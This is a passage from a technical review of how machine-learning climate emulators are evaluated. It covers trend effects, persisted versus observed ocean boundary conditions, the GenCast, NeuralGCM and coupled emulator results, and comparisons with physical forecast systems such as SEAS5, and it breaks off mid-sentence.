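All the formulas so far assume a stable climate. In a warming climate, a forecast can score well without predicting whether a given year will be warmer or colder than the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region warms steadily by 0.02 °C a year for 30 years and that individual years scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The trend contributes a variance of about 0.03 °C² and the scatter 0.04 °C². A forecast consisting only of the straight line has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.03/0.07} \approx 0.65$ with the observations, and its squared-error skill against the 30-year average is 0.43.

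The trend can also hide differences in skill. If a forecast that captures only the trend has a correlation of 0.65, one that also captures the year-to-year scatter with a correlation of 0.3 reaches only 0.69 overall. Two emulators with these scores would look about equally good, although only one has any skill at predicting how individual years depart from the trend.

The problem is worse when the climatology is an average of the 20 years before the target. Forecasters often use this average, as Martin and colleagues did, because a real forecast could not have used later data. The middle of that period is about ten years before the target, so in the example this climatology is 0.21 °C too cold, and the straight line now beats it with a skill of about 0.5. Persistence is less affected, because today's anomaly already includes the warming to date. Damped persistence lies in between, because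 it shrinks the anomaly towards an outdated normal, unless the forecaster lets the normal rise.

The usual remedy is detrending. The evaluator fits a straight line to the observed series and another to the forecasts, subtracts each line and scores what remains. In the example, the first forecast becomes a constant zero and the second keeps its correlation of 0.3. Panahi and Bracco also removed a linear trend when they searched their 32 numbers for the most persistent combinations, because the warming would otherwise count as one of the most persistent signals.

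Detrending fits a line to the whole record, including years after each target, so a detrended score describes a forecast that nobody could have issued. In a record of 20 or 30 years, a couple of strong El Niños near one end can tilt the line, and subtracting it then removes real variability. People planning for next summer also care about the warming. The alternative is to score the forecasts without detrending and include the trend in the baseline, for instance as a line fitted only to the years before each target. An emulator that beats this baseline has skill beyond extrapolating the trend.

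### When the trend is the whole task: linear regression on ClimateBench

Some emulators estimate how the climate of 2080 or 2100 would differ under a given path of emissions, rather than forecasting particular years, so the trend is the signal they try to predict. Linear regression is a natural baseline for them. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) showed this using ClimateBench, a standard test in which an emulator is trained on several emission scenarios run on a physical model and then predicts the years 2080 to 2100 of a scenario it has not seen.

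Lütjens and colleagues use linear pattern scaling as their baseline. One regression predicts the global average temperature from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and then a second regression for each grid cell predicts the local temperature or rainfall from that average. They gave the method only emissions, whereas earlier users of the benchmark had given it the true global temperatures, which made the comparison with neural networks unfair.

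With about 28,000 parameters, the linear model beat ClimaX, a network with 108 million, on maps of three of the four variables: temperature (a normalised error of 0.079 against 0.085), rainfall (1.87 against 2.19) and heavy rainfall (2.25 against 2.68). ClimaX was better on globally averaged rainfall and on the difference between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on local air pollution that the linear model ignores. If every column of the benchmark counts equally, each model wins six of twelve. The result therefore does not show that linear regression beats deep learning in general, but it did upset the ranking, because other researchers had been citing deep-learning emulators as the benchmark's best performers.

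The rainfall result puzzled the researchers because local rainfall does not respond linearly to warming. They suspected that the ClimateBench targets were the cause. ClimateBench averages only three runs of the physical model for each scenario, which leaves a lot of chance variation in the maps. A flexible network can learn chance swings that last for decades as if emissions had caused them, while a linear model is too constrained to fit them.

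To test this, they switched to another physical model with 50 runs for each scenario. They trained pattern scaling, which is linear, and a smaller neural network on averages of 1 to 50 runs, and scored both against the average of all 50. For rainfall, pattern scaling had the lower error when the training data averaged three runs, the two were about equal at around six, and the network did better with more. With all 50 runs, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day, against 0.0785 for pattern scaling. For temperature, pattern scaling had the lower error at every size, with 0.099 °C against 0.135 °C at 50 runs.

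Which method did better on rainfall therefore depended on how many runs went into the data. With some selections of three runs the network beat the linear method, and Lütjens and colleagues point out that a different draw of three runs might also have reversed the original ranking. The network in this experiment was not ClimaX, so the result is not direct evidence about that larger model. Lütjens and colleagues also stopped the network's training when its error on the test data stopped improving. This gave the network an advantage, which makes its loss on temperature stronger evidence for the linear method and its narrow win on rainfall weaker evidence for the network.

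## Free-running and externally constrained simulations, and how their skill decays

Many emulator runs use information from after the forecast starts, which an empirical baseline does not. An atmospheric emulator must be given a sea surface temperature at every step, and the run's score depends heavily on where that temperature comes from. If two emulators are given different sea surface temperatures, the difference in their scores may reflect the temperatures more than the emulators.

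### Four ways to supply the ocean

In an externally constrained simulation, the modeller feeds the atmospheric model sea surface temperatures for the target period, taken from a reanalysis, as the run proceeds. Climate modellers have tested atmospheric models this way for decades. AIMIP applies the design to learned models, and *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intermediate step towards coupled ones. Such a run cannot serve as a forecast, because nobody knows those sea temperatures in advance.

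Persisted boundary conditions remove that objection. Write $T(t_0)$ for the sea surface temperature at some point on the starting day and $C(t)$ for the normal value there on day $t$. The emulator then receives

$$T_b(t) = C(t) + \big[T(t_0) - C(t_0)\big],$$

which is the normal seasonal cycle plus the starting anomaly. The GenCast and NeuralGCM studies both took this recipe from a 2010 hurricane experiment with a physical atmospheric model. For the normal values, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen averaged the years 1979–2018, and Zhang and colleagues averaged 1991–2020, so for most of their test dates the average includes later years. That looks like a leak of future information, but it is a small one. The formula can also be written as $T(t_0) + [C(t) - C(t_0)]$, in which the overall level of the climatology cancels. Only the normal change between the two dates remains, and that depends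 little on the choice of decades, except perhaps near sea ice.

An initialised coupled run starts the ocean and atmosphere from observed states and then lets them interact. SEAS5 works this way, as do a few learned systems that emulate only the surface or upper layers of the ocean. In *SamudrACE*, Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that such simplified oceans give accurate seasonal forecasts, but consider them insufficient for realistic El Niño variability in long simulations.

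An uninitialised free run also computes its own ocean, but its starting state does not represent the real ocean on any particular date. It may start from year 401 of a physical model's simulation and continue for centuries. It uses no future information, so anyone could publish it in advance, but an El Niño in its year 30 does not correspond to any real El Niño.

| Configuration | Ocean after the start | Possible as a real forecast? | What the score measures |
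|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean | Temperatures of the target period | No | Response of the atmosphere to a known ocean |
| Persisted boundary conditions | Seasonal cycle plus starting anomaly | Yes | Forecast skill with a very simple ocean forecast |
| Initialised coupled run | Computed, from an observed start | Yes | Forecast skill of the whole system |
| Uninitialised free run | Computed, from an arbitrary start | Only of statistics, without dates | Realism of the simulated variability |

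### What authors mean by "free-running"

Meinshausen and colleagues call an emulator free-running if it runs without a prescribed sea surface temperature or ocean state. They classify SamudrACE as free-running, and ACE2 and NeuralGCM as partly so. They also count their own emulator as free-running, although it receives the global average temperature and heat uptake from a simple climate model.

Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman (2026) point out in *FASST* that their free-running simulation uses no restoring, a correction that continually pulls the sea surface temperature back towards a reference value. In *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation*, Wu, Duncan and colleagues (2026) use "free-running" for the centuries in which a coupled emulator steps forward on its own output. The free-running models in *ClimateBench v2.0* receive the history of greenhouse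 gases and aerosols, but no weather or ocean observations.

The term "free-running" is most misleading when an atmospheric emulator runs for decades over observed sea temperatures. The emulator runs freely in the sense that its winds are not corrected towards observations, but its El Niño rainfall occurs in the right years because the sea temperatures contain the observed El Niño events. A correlation with the observed sequence of years means something quite different here than in a coupled run. To interpret it, a reader needs to know whether the run started from an observed state and what inputs it received afterwards.

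### A toy model of decaying skill

A model with two equations shows how much the source of the ocean can matter. Let $o_t$ be the ocean anomaly in month $t$ and $a_t$ the atmospheric anomaly, both with a variance of 1:

$$o_{t+1} = 0.9\,o_t + \sqrt{0.19}\;w_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = 0.8\,o_t + 0.6\,e_t .$$

Here $w$ and $e$ are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The first equation is a monthly version of Hasselmann's ocean model, with a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.9. In the second, the atmosphere has a correlation of 0.8 with the ocean beneath it, and the rest is weather. If an emulator has learned the second equation perfectly and the forecast is the mean of a very large ensemble, the weather averages out and the forecast is 0.8 times whatever ocean value the modeller supplied.

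With the observed ocean, the forecast for month $\tau$ is $0.8\,o_\tau$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $a_\tau$ at every lead time. With a persisted ocean the forecast is $0.8\,o_0$. Its correlation with the outcome is the correlation between $a_\tau$ and $o_0$, which is

$$r(\tau) = 0.8 \times 0.9^{\tau}.$$

The ocean in an uninitialised run is independent of the real one, so the correlation between them is zero at every lead time. This would be true even if the emulator or physical model were flawless.

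| Month | Correlation, observed ocean | Correlation, persisted ocean | Squared error, observed ocean | Squared error, persisted ocean | Squared error, damped ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The squared errors are scaled so that climatology has an error of 1. In the last column, the modeller multiplies the starting anomaly by $0.9^\tau$ before giving it to the emulator. This damping lowers the error without changing the correlation, as it does for an empirical baseline. Without it, the persisted run becomes worse than climatology after about six and a half months, when its correlation falls to 0.4. In the seasonal studies of GenCast and NeuralGCM, the modellers held the anomaly at full strength.

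In this toy world, even a perfect coupled model could not raise the correlation, because the best forecast of $o_\tau$ is $0.9^\tau o_0$, a rescaled version of the persisted ocean. A coupled ocean adds correlation only where the future depends on more than the present surface anomaly, as in the invented El Niño matrix of the linear inverse model. There, a six-month forecast from surface temperature alone has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, and adding the warm water below the surface raises it to 0.78. With the same 0.8 link to the atmosphere, the atmospheric forecasts would have correlations of 0.48 and 0.62.

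The toy model ignores seasons, but real anomalies last longer in some seasons than in others. The advantage of *HClimRep-Ocean* over persistence was smallest in winter, when persistence is already an excellent forecast. Zhang and colleagues, whose hurricane forecasts all start in July, similarly warn that persisted anomalies may be a less reasonable assumption for other starting dates.

Ensemble size also affects skill. Each run produces its own random weather, so in the toy model a single run's correlation with reality would be 0.64 even with observed ocean temperatures. Comparing one run that uses observed temperatures with the mean of many runs that use persisted temperatures would therefore mix the effect of the ocean temperatures with the effect of averaging.

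### GenCast over two oceans

Antonio, Strommen and Christensen ran GenCast from 1 November of each year from 1994 to 2024, making 20 forecasts with persisted sea surface temperature anomalies and 20 with the sea surface temperatures that ERA5 later recorded. They averaged December to February, removed linear trends and computed the anomaly correlation at each point. They compared these forecasts with 20 members of SEAS5, which simulates the ocean itself. The regional averages are as follows.

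| Anomaly correlation, December–February | GenCast, persisted ocean | GenCast, observed ocean | SEAS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Temperature, northern extratropics | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Temperature, southern extratropics | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Sea level pressure, tropics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Sea level pressure, northern extratropics | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
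| Sea level pressure, southern extratropics | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Rainfall, tropics | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rainfall, northern extratropics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Rainfall, southern extratropics | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because only the ocean differs. For tropical temperature, persisting the ocean anomaly instead of using the observed ocean lowers the correlation by 0.22, to 74% of its original value. This is roughly the loss expected from fading sea temperature anomalies. For a winter average from a 1 November start, the toy model would keep 81% of the correlation with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.9, and 74% with one of about 0.86. Tropical pressure keeps 90%, possibly because it follows the broad pattern of El Niño, which outlasts most local anomalies.

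Some of the gain in temperature skill is almost automatic, because air two metres above the sea takes on nearly the temperature of the water. Over the ocean, the run's correlations with observed temperatures are close to 1. The correlation of 0.85 therefore partly reflects the ocean temperatures that the modellers supplied. It confirms, as they point out, that GenCast uses its ocean input properly, but it is a poor guide to how well the model would forecast temperature on land.

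Forecast skill for pressure over the northern extratropics hardly depends on the choice of ocean. The three correlations are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.28, and a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the year-to-year variance. Better sea temperatures would improve GenCast's forecasts very little here. The remaining variance may be unpredictable, or it may depend on things GenCast lacks, such as sea ice or a coupled ocean. SEAS5 has both and does no better, so most of it is more likely to be unpredictable. But SEAS5 may use this extra information badly, since physical models have long had trouble with winter circulation over the North Atlantic.

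The same reasoning applies to land, where GenCast had low skill even with the observed ocean and the modellers blamed missing information about the land surface. SEAS5 has that information, yet over large parts of the extratropics it was not significantly better than GenCast with a persisted ocean. GenCast did slightly better over eastern Europe and western Russia, and clearly better over parts of the Andes and the Himalayas. The experiment shows that ocean temperatures alone are not enough for land forecasts, but it gives only weak evidence that adding soil moisture would fix them.

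Maps of individual winters show the errors caused by holding the ocean anomaly fixed. In the strong La Niña winter of 2010–11, GenCast with a persisted ocean reproduced the dry tropical Pacific and the wet region around Indonesia, but it made Hudson Bay, the eastern Pacific and the Indian Ocean too wet. These errors disappeared with the observed ocean. In the El Niño winter of 2015–16, the persisted run made Indonesia too dry, which the observed ocean also corrected. SEAS5 produced extra rain over the Amazon that winter that did not appear in observations. The persisted run also warms too fast over the Arctic from one decade to the next, probably because the starting anomalies do not represent later changes in sea ice.

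The comparison with SEAS5 is harder to interpret because the two systems differ in their atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. It also puts SEAS5 at a disadvantage by using fewer than its full 51 members. The modellers did not correct either system for errors that change with lead time, although weather centres routinely do so. With those reservations, GenCast run with a persisted ocean, the only version that could have been a real forecast, trails SEAS5 in the tropics and roughly matches it in the northern extratropics. Its probabilities have little skill relative to climatology.

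### Why the observed ocean is not a ceiling

A run with observed sea temperatures may not show the best skill an emulator could achieve. In the table's row for tropical pressure, SEAS5 reached 0.77 while forecasting its ocean, whereas GenCast reached 0.69 with the observed ocean supplied in advance. A better atmospheric model in SEAS5 could explain the difference, but supplying the observed ocean can also reduce skill.

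In the toy model the sea affects the air, but in reality the air also affects the sea. A calm, sunny spell warms the tropical sea, the warm water feeds thunderstorms, and the clouds then shade the sea and cool it. If the modeller prescribes the warm water, the storms can't cool it, and the model may keep producing rain that in nature would have stopped. Outside the tropics, a cold wind cools the sea surface, which then gives less heat to the air, so the air anomaly lasts longer. A prescribed sea doesn't cool in response, so it acts as an unlimited store of heat and removes air temperature anomalies too quickly. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen suspect that the lack of this two-way exchange is one reason why using the observed ocean improved pressure forecasts so little.

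The error can also go the other way, because observed sea temperatures partly reflect the weather that the model is supposed to predict. In the toy ocean, one month's random forcing has a standard deviation $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$ times that of the sea temperature. That month's weather could therefore have a correlation of up to 0.44 with the sea temperature at the end of the month, even if the sea had no effect on the air. A neural network trained on reanalysis learns only which sea temperatures and weather occur together, so it could learn to infer the weather from the sea temperature and reach a score that no forecast could match. Nobody has measured how much of GenCast's score comes from this.

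Forecast skill with persisted boundary conditions is not a strict lower bound either. Zhang and colleagues regard the skill of their hurricane forecasts as a lower bound because a more realistic ocean should improve it. That is plausible for a good ocean model, but an ocean emulator that drifts, or that predicts surface temperature less accurately than damped persistence as *HClimRep-Ocean* did, could make the forecasts worse.

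### Hurricane seasons with NeuralGCM

Zhang and colleagues ran NeuralGCM from 1 July to the end of November in each year from 1990 to 2023, 20 times per season, with persisted anomalies of sea temperature and sea ice. They used deterministic and stochastic forms of the version with cells of about 1.4°. The deterministic form always gives the same result from the same starting state, so they varied the starting states slightly. The stochastic form adds random elements as it runs.

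The ensemble mean of the deterministic form had a correlation of about 0.7 with the observed number of storms in the North Atlantic and the Northeast Pacific, but it did poorly in the Northwest Pacific and the North Indian Ocean. For accumulated cyclone energy, the sum of the squared wind speeds of all storms, the correlations were 0.68 in the North Atlantic, 0.59 in the Northeast Pacific and 0.43 in the Northwest Pacific.

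For comparison, Zhang and colleagues matched the years and ensemble sizes of two earlier studies that used physical models. HiRAM is an atmospheric model with 25 km cells that also used persisted anomalies. FLOR is a coupled model that computes its own ocean. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Correlation with observed storm counts | HiRAM, 1990–2010 | NeuralGCM, same years | FLOR, 1981–2014 | NeuralGCM, same years |
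|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 0.88 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Northeast Pacific | 0.61 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.53–0.65 |
| Northwest Pacific | 0.34 | 0.19–0.47 | 0.27–0.44 | 0.09–0.23 |

The comparison with HiRAM is the fairer test of the emulated atmosphere, since both models used the same assumption about the ocean. NeuralGCM comes close to HiRAM in all three regions, even though its grid cells are several times wider. It performs comparably to FLOR except in the Northwest Pacific, where its interval lies entirely below FLOR's. FLOR's coupled ocean may help there, but the table can't isolate that effect because the two models differ in too many other ways.

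The 2020 season is more direct evidence that persisting sea temperature anomalies reduces skill. NeuralGCM missed about half of that year's Atlantic storms because it produced almost none in the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico. It did produce storms there in an earlier run by its developers, which used the sea temperatures observed in 2020. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the missed storms to the persisted anomalies. But 2020 is a single, unusually active season, and the model also tends to predict too few storms in other extreme years.

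Skill decays in forecasts of the large-scale conditions that favour or suppress storms. In the main regions where tropical storms form, forecasts of air temperature and 500 hPa height correlated significantly with ERA5 in every month from July to November. Correlations for surface pressure and wind shear, the change of wind with height that tears young storms apart, started much lower and in places stayed significant into August. Outside the tropics, where sea temperatures matter less, skill soon disappeared.

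Skill for monthly storm counts was also highest in July and lower afterwards, though it did not fall steadily. The simulated season ends too early, with October and November accounting for 17% of simulated storm tracks but 25% of observed ones. Zhang and colleagues list the frozen anomalies and the settings of the storm-detection program as possible causes.

Another baseline for the forecasts is a simple empirical rule that holds June's average anomaly constant through the season. NeuralGCM's correlations were generally higher, but this baseline is weaker than it may look. The June average is centred on the middle of the month, two weeks before NeuralGCM's starting state. The rule also carries forward atmospheric anomalies, which fade quickly, rather than ocean anomalies. A regression of August wind shear on 1 July sea temperatures would use the same source of predictability as NeuralGCM,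 and would be a harder test of whether the simulated atmosphere adds anything.

Spurious waves spoiled about one in ten of the stochastic runs, so Zhang and colleagues replaced a run with climatology if the variation in the height of the 500 hPa surface along any circle of latitude exceeded twice its starting value. A forecaster could have done the same in real time, since the check uses only the run itself. Replacing two of 20 members on average shrinks the ensemble-mean anomaly by about a tenth. This doesn't affect the correlation if every year loses about the same number of runs, but it adds noise if the failures cluster in certain years. The stochastic and deterministic forms of the model still had similar skill for storms.

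In a preliminary comparison of pressure heights, temperature and wind shear, 20 SEAS5 members had higher correlations than NeuralGCM, especially at longer lead times. The toy model predicts this pattern for a frozen ocean. But SEAS5 and NeuralGCM also differ in resolution and nearly everything else, so the lead-time dependence only suggests that the frozen ocean is the cause.

### Judging a run whose dates mean nothing

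A coupled emulator that runs on its own for a century can't predict the year of an El Niño, and it shouldn't be penalized for this. Watson-Parris and colleagues say that climate models of all kinds should reproduce the statistical properties of internal variability but not its exact course. *ClimateBench v2.0* requires a model that computes its own sea temperatures to show a realistic El Niño over at least 100 years of simulation with constant greenhouse gases. The Niño 3.4 index must have the right amplitude and a spectral peak at periods between two and seven years, and tropical rainfall must respond to it in the right places. The protocol leaves out El Niño's effects outside the tropics because even large ensembles constrain them poorly.

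The hundred-year minimum is needed because El Niño variability can differ widely between shorter periods. Wu and colleagues split 400 years of a simulation by a physical model, E3SMv3, into ten 40-year blocks and computed the El Niño spectrum of each. The power at the peak varied about fourfold between blocks, although nothing in the model or its external conditions changed. An emulator with twice or half the power of the observed record over 40 years could therefore still be good. Evaluators can extend a physical model's simulation until a difference from it is meaningful, but they can't do the same with observations of the Pacific.

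| Emulator | Atmosphere | Ocean | Reference model | El Niño in the free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamudrACE | ACE2, trained on CM4 | Learned | CM4 | Right period, too regular, La Niñas too weak |
| SamudrACE-E3SMv3 | ACE2 with random elements | Learned | E3SMv3 | Close to the reference, power slightly low |
| ACE2-NEMO | ACE2, trained on ERA5 | Physical (NEMO) | EC-Earth | Very weak, no distinct period |
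| FASST | Network without memory | Physical (POP2) | CESM2 | Standard deviation 0.62 K against 1.02 K |

SamudrACE couples ACE2 to Samudra, a learned full-depth ocean model. ACE2 takes 20 six-hour steps over a fixed sea surface. Samudra then takes one five-day step, driven by the average heat, water and wind forcing over those steps, and passes the new sea surface temperatures back to ACE2. Duncan and colleagues first trained the two models separately on 155 years of output from the physical model CM4, using CM4 data as each one's input from the other, and then fine-tuned them together. The coupled model produces El Niño, which neither model can do alone, with variability that peaks at a period of three years, as in CM4.

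The errors are in the details of the variability. In five 200-year runs, El Niños reach 2.1 K but La Niñas only −1.6 K, compared with −2.4 K in CM4. Power is too high at periods of two to four years and too low at longer periods. The index is also unrealistically well correlated with its own value 36 months earlier. This correlation would matter if anyone used the model for forecasts, because it would make El Niño seem predictable three years ahead, which it is not in CM4.

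Duncan and colleagues trained the ocean part alone on records of different lengths to test how much data it needs to learn such behaviour. The error in the average state stopped falling after about 80 years for most variables, but El Niño variability kept improving between 80 and 160 years. ERA5 reaches back only to 1940, so an emulator of the real ocean would have to learn El Niño from roughly half of those 160 years, with much sparser observations below the surface.

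A good average climate does not guarantee good variability either. Wu and colleagues trained the same deterministic emulator of E3SMv3 twice, with different random seeds. One version had a plausible El Niño, but in the other, El Niño collapsed into a nearly periodic oscillation. The errors in their 400-year averages were almost the same, at 0.67 K and 0.41 mm a day for the plausible version and 0.66 K and 0.37 mm a day for the collapsed one, so choosing by average climate would have favored the collapsed version.

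Adding randomness helped Wu and colleagues' emulator, and both versions trained with a stochastic atmosphere produced irregular El Niños of about the right period. Variability in the Gulf Stream region also moved closer to that of E3SMv3, where the standard deviation of monthly sea temperature anomalies is 1.27 K, compared with 0.55 K in the deterministic emulator and 0.74 K in the stochastic one. This fits Hasselmann's model, because a deterministic emulator that predicts average weather removes much of the random forcing that drives ocean variability.

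FASST simplifies further by using an atmosphere with no memory. Every six hours, a small network estimates the exchange of heat, water and momentum from the present and previous day's sea temperature and sea ice, together with the incoming sunlight. A physical model, POP2, simulates the ocean, and a second network updates the sea ice. Aggarwal and colleagues ran FASST for 140 years. After a warm phase of about three decades, its global average sea temperature settled at 291.30 K, against 291.25 K in its reference, CESM2. Its El Niño is weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.62 K against 1.02 K, or 37% of the reference's variance. This may be partly because the first network explains only 63% to 73% of the variance in wind stress on held-out data. The rest depends on weather that the network's inputs don't contain, so the ocean model doesn't receive it.

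ACE2-NEMO is the most revealing of the four because its atmosphere model, ACE2, had already done well over prescribed oceans. *ACE2-NEMO* (Antonio, Strommen and colleagues, 2026) connected the ERA5-trained ACE2 to the physical ocean model NEMO without retraining. In 70-year runs, the system stayed stable, with a realistic average state and seasonal cycle. The rainfall that accompanies a warm Niño 3.4 region also fell in broadly the right places in the tropical Pacific, but the Indian Ocean showed almost the opposite of the expected pattern.

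But El Niño barely appeared. The simulated index varied very little, and its spectrum was indistinguishable from red noise, the slow random variation that Hasselmann's equation produces for a single variable. If the index is red noise, the best forecast of it from its own past is damped persistence.

The cause seems to be a weak wind response. In nature, warming in the eastern Pacific reduces the temperature contrast along the equator, which weakens the trade winds. Less cold water then rises in the east, and the surface warms further. This loop, called the Bjerknes feedback, lets a small anomaly grow into an El Niño. Antonio and colleagues found that the winds in ACE2-NEMO respond to the temperature contrast much more weakly than those in ERA5, EC-Earth or SamudrACE. The response was also weak when they ran ACE2 alone over sea temperatures taken from EC-Earth, so the coupling software is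 probably not the cause.

This fault becomes serious once the winds have to drive the ocean, but a test over a prescribed ocean would have penalised it only mildly. Weak winds can't affect prescribed sea temperatures, so El Niño appears at the right time however poorly the model would have sustained it. Weak winds also can't affect the sea temperatures in a four-month forecast over persisted anomalies.

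It is less clear why SamudrACE avoids this. Antonio and colleagues suggest that training the atmosphere and ocean together taught ACE2 the feedback. Duncan and colleagues, however, report that this training left ACE2's response to sea temperatures largely unchanged, though they were discussing rainfall and the winds may have behaved differently. The training data may also explain the difference, since SamudrACE's atmosphere learned from 155 years of CM4 data and ACE2-NEMO's from the shorter ERA5 record. Antonio and colleagues mention the small number of El Niños in ERA5, the lack of random elements in ACE2, and the six-hour delay in the exchange between air and sea.

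The free-run tests provide indirect evidence about forecast skill. If a coupled emulator with ACE2-NEMO's weak feedback started from the observed Pacific during a strong El Niño, the anomaly would probably decay too fast, and the forecast could be less skillful than one with persisted boundary conditions. An emulator with SamudrACE's excessive regularity would probably sustain the cycle for too long. None of these four systems has yet made forecasts from observed ocean states, and Antonio and colleagues suggest trying coupled seasonal forecasts with ACE2.

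## Physical models as benchmarks: parent simulations and operational forecast systems

An empirical baseline shows whether an emulator has learned more than the tendency of anomalies to persist. A comparison with a physical model can show more, but what it shows depends on the model and how modellers ran it. To test whether an emulator is faithful, developers compare it with its parent, the physical model that supplied its training data. Others compare it with a free-running simulator, which receives no correction from observations and can be easy to beat. Forecasters care most about the comparison with an operational system such as SEAS5 or GloSea, in which a weather centre combines a physical model with current observations, an ensemble and corrections for known errors.

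### The parent model and its second run

Ai2 scored the version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD against a noise floor, the difference between two SHiELD runs from slightly different starts. A short calculation shows why this is a sensible yardstick. Suppose that the parent's yearly mean temperature at some place has a long-term average $\mu$ and varies by chance from year to year with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $N$ independent years from one run is then $\mu$ plus a chance error with variance $\sigma^2/N$. A second run has its own chance error of the same size, so the expected squared difference between the two averages is $2\sigma^2/N$, although both runs come from the same model. An emulator with the right variability but a long-term average that is off by $b$ has an expected squared difference of $b^2 + 2\sigma^2/N$. The ratio of its root-mean-square error to the floor is

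$$R = \sqrt{1 + \frac{N b^2}{2\sigma^2}}.$$

By this formula, ACE2's ratios of 1.1 to 1.5 for ten-year averages mean that its long-term averages were off by about 0.2 to 0.5 times the standard deviation of a single year. With 100-year averages, the same errors would give ratios of about 1.8 to 3.7, because longer runs lower the floor but not the emulator's bias. A ratio close to 1 can therefore come from a good emulator or from short runs.

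An emulator can also score below the floor if its developers average ten of its runs before comparing them with one run of the parent, because averaging removes most of the emulator's chance error. A perfect emulator would then have a ratio of about 0.74. Averaging ten runs of the parent would give the same ratio, so the lower score would not make the emulator better than a second run of the parent.

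A single second run of the parent simulation is a poor benchmark for an emulator's forecasts. Let $p$ be the share of the variance of a winter average that the starting state determines, with weather accounting for the rest. A second run from almost the same start has the same predictable part but different weather, so its squared error is $2(1-p)$ in units of the total variance. The mean of $M$ such runs has an error of $(1-p)(1+1/M)$. If $p$ is 0.16, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 for a very large ensemble, the second run has an error of 1.68, the mean of 20 runs has 0.88, and climatology has 1. An emulator trained on squared error tends to predict something close to the average outcome, so it could beat the second run by a wide margin without imitating its parent any better. The parent's ensemble mean is therefore the fairer limit on forecast skill.

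A physical parent model also lets researchers test an emulator under conditions that have never occurred. Bretherton (2025), in *New applications of the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE)*, describes one such test. Ai2 trained a version of ACE2 on 50 years of output from EAMv3, the atmospheric part of the physical model E3SMv3. The researchers then warmed and cooled the sea surface in one patch of ocean at a time to see how the Earth's radiation balance responded. The full analysis takes 107 pairs of simulations, each at least a decade long. It took many millions of processor hours with EAMv3 and 33 hours on one graphics processor with ACE2. ACE2's map of the response was surprisingly close to EAMv3's, though not close enough to replace it.

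A group at Colorado State University ran the same kind of analysis with a version of ACE2 trained on observations. The results concern the real climate more directly, but, as Bretherton says, there is no rigorous way to test them, because nobody can warm one patch of the real ocean for a decade and measure the effect.

### An uncorrected simulator as the baseline

An emulator trained on a reanalysis learns from observations that a physical model running alone does not receive, so it can outperform the model used to produce the reanalysis. Skákala, Higgs and Moffat (2026), in *Deep learning model emulators for marine biogeochemistry forecasting from days to decades*, found this for marine plankton and nutrients. They emulated ERSEM, a model with 52 variables for life and chemistry in open water, in a single water column 50 m deep off Plymouth.

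They made two sets of training data. One came from what they call a free run of ERSEM, which was free only in that no satellite data corrected the plankton. The run received hourly weather from ERA5, and the modellers steadily pulled its temperature and salinity towards local measurements and its nutrients towards their seasonal averages. The other set was a reanalysis, in which satellite chlorophyll measurements corrected an ensemble of 100 runs, almost daily in spring and summer. Emulators trained on the reanalysis beat ERSEM's forecast skill by 50–60% for several key variables, including phytoplankton and zooplankton.

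The gain is probably due to bias in the simulator. Forecasts of chlorophyll around the UK have large errors that vary with the season, and Skákala and colleagues expect emulators trained on a reanalysis to learn to correct them implicitly. Removing bias could by itself produce a gain of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulator's forecasts are too high by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$. An emulator with the same scatter and no bias has an error of 0.5, which is 55% lower, but its forecasts distinguish high days from low ones no better. Subtracting the simulator's average error from its forecasts would reduce the error by the same amount.

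The emulator is still useful if it makes better forecasts with less computation. But to find out whether it represents the dynamics better than the simulator does, an evaluator would have to correct the simulator's bias first. For zooplankton, agreement with the reanalysis is weaker evidence than agreement with net samples from the Channel, because the reanalysis uses no zooplankton measurements. Its zooplankton is ERSEM's response to corrected phytoplankton.

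### How SEAS5 and GloSea produce a forecast

Weather centres do not issue the raw output of a simulator. *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* (Palma, Peraza and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF runs SEAS5, which couples ECMWF's atmospheric model to an ocean model (NEMO) and a sea ice model (LIM2). On the first day of each month, ECMWF starts the model from the best available estimate of the current state of the climate system, obtained by combining observations with a model, and makes 51 forecasts of up to seven months.

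GloSea5, an earlier version of the GloSea forecast system, had 42 ensemble members, according to *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, a disease study that used its forecasts. GloSea5 used the Met Office's HadGEM3 model, with ocean cells of 0.25° and atmospheric cells of 0.83° by 0.56°. Small random disturbances to the model's physics made the members differ.

A physical model started from observations does not stay close to the real climate. It moves towards its own preferred climate, which may have a colder Pacific or a stronger jet stream, and this movement is called drift. Navarra and Navarra (2025), in *DeepSeasons*, explain the usual remedy. The centre runs the same system for many past years and averages these hindcasts to find the model's normal state for each start month and lead time. It subtracts that average from the new forecast. If $f(y,\tau)$ is the forecast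 for year $y$ at lead time $\tau$, the forecast anomaly is

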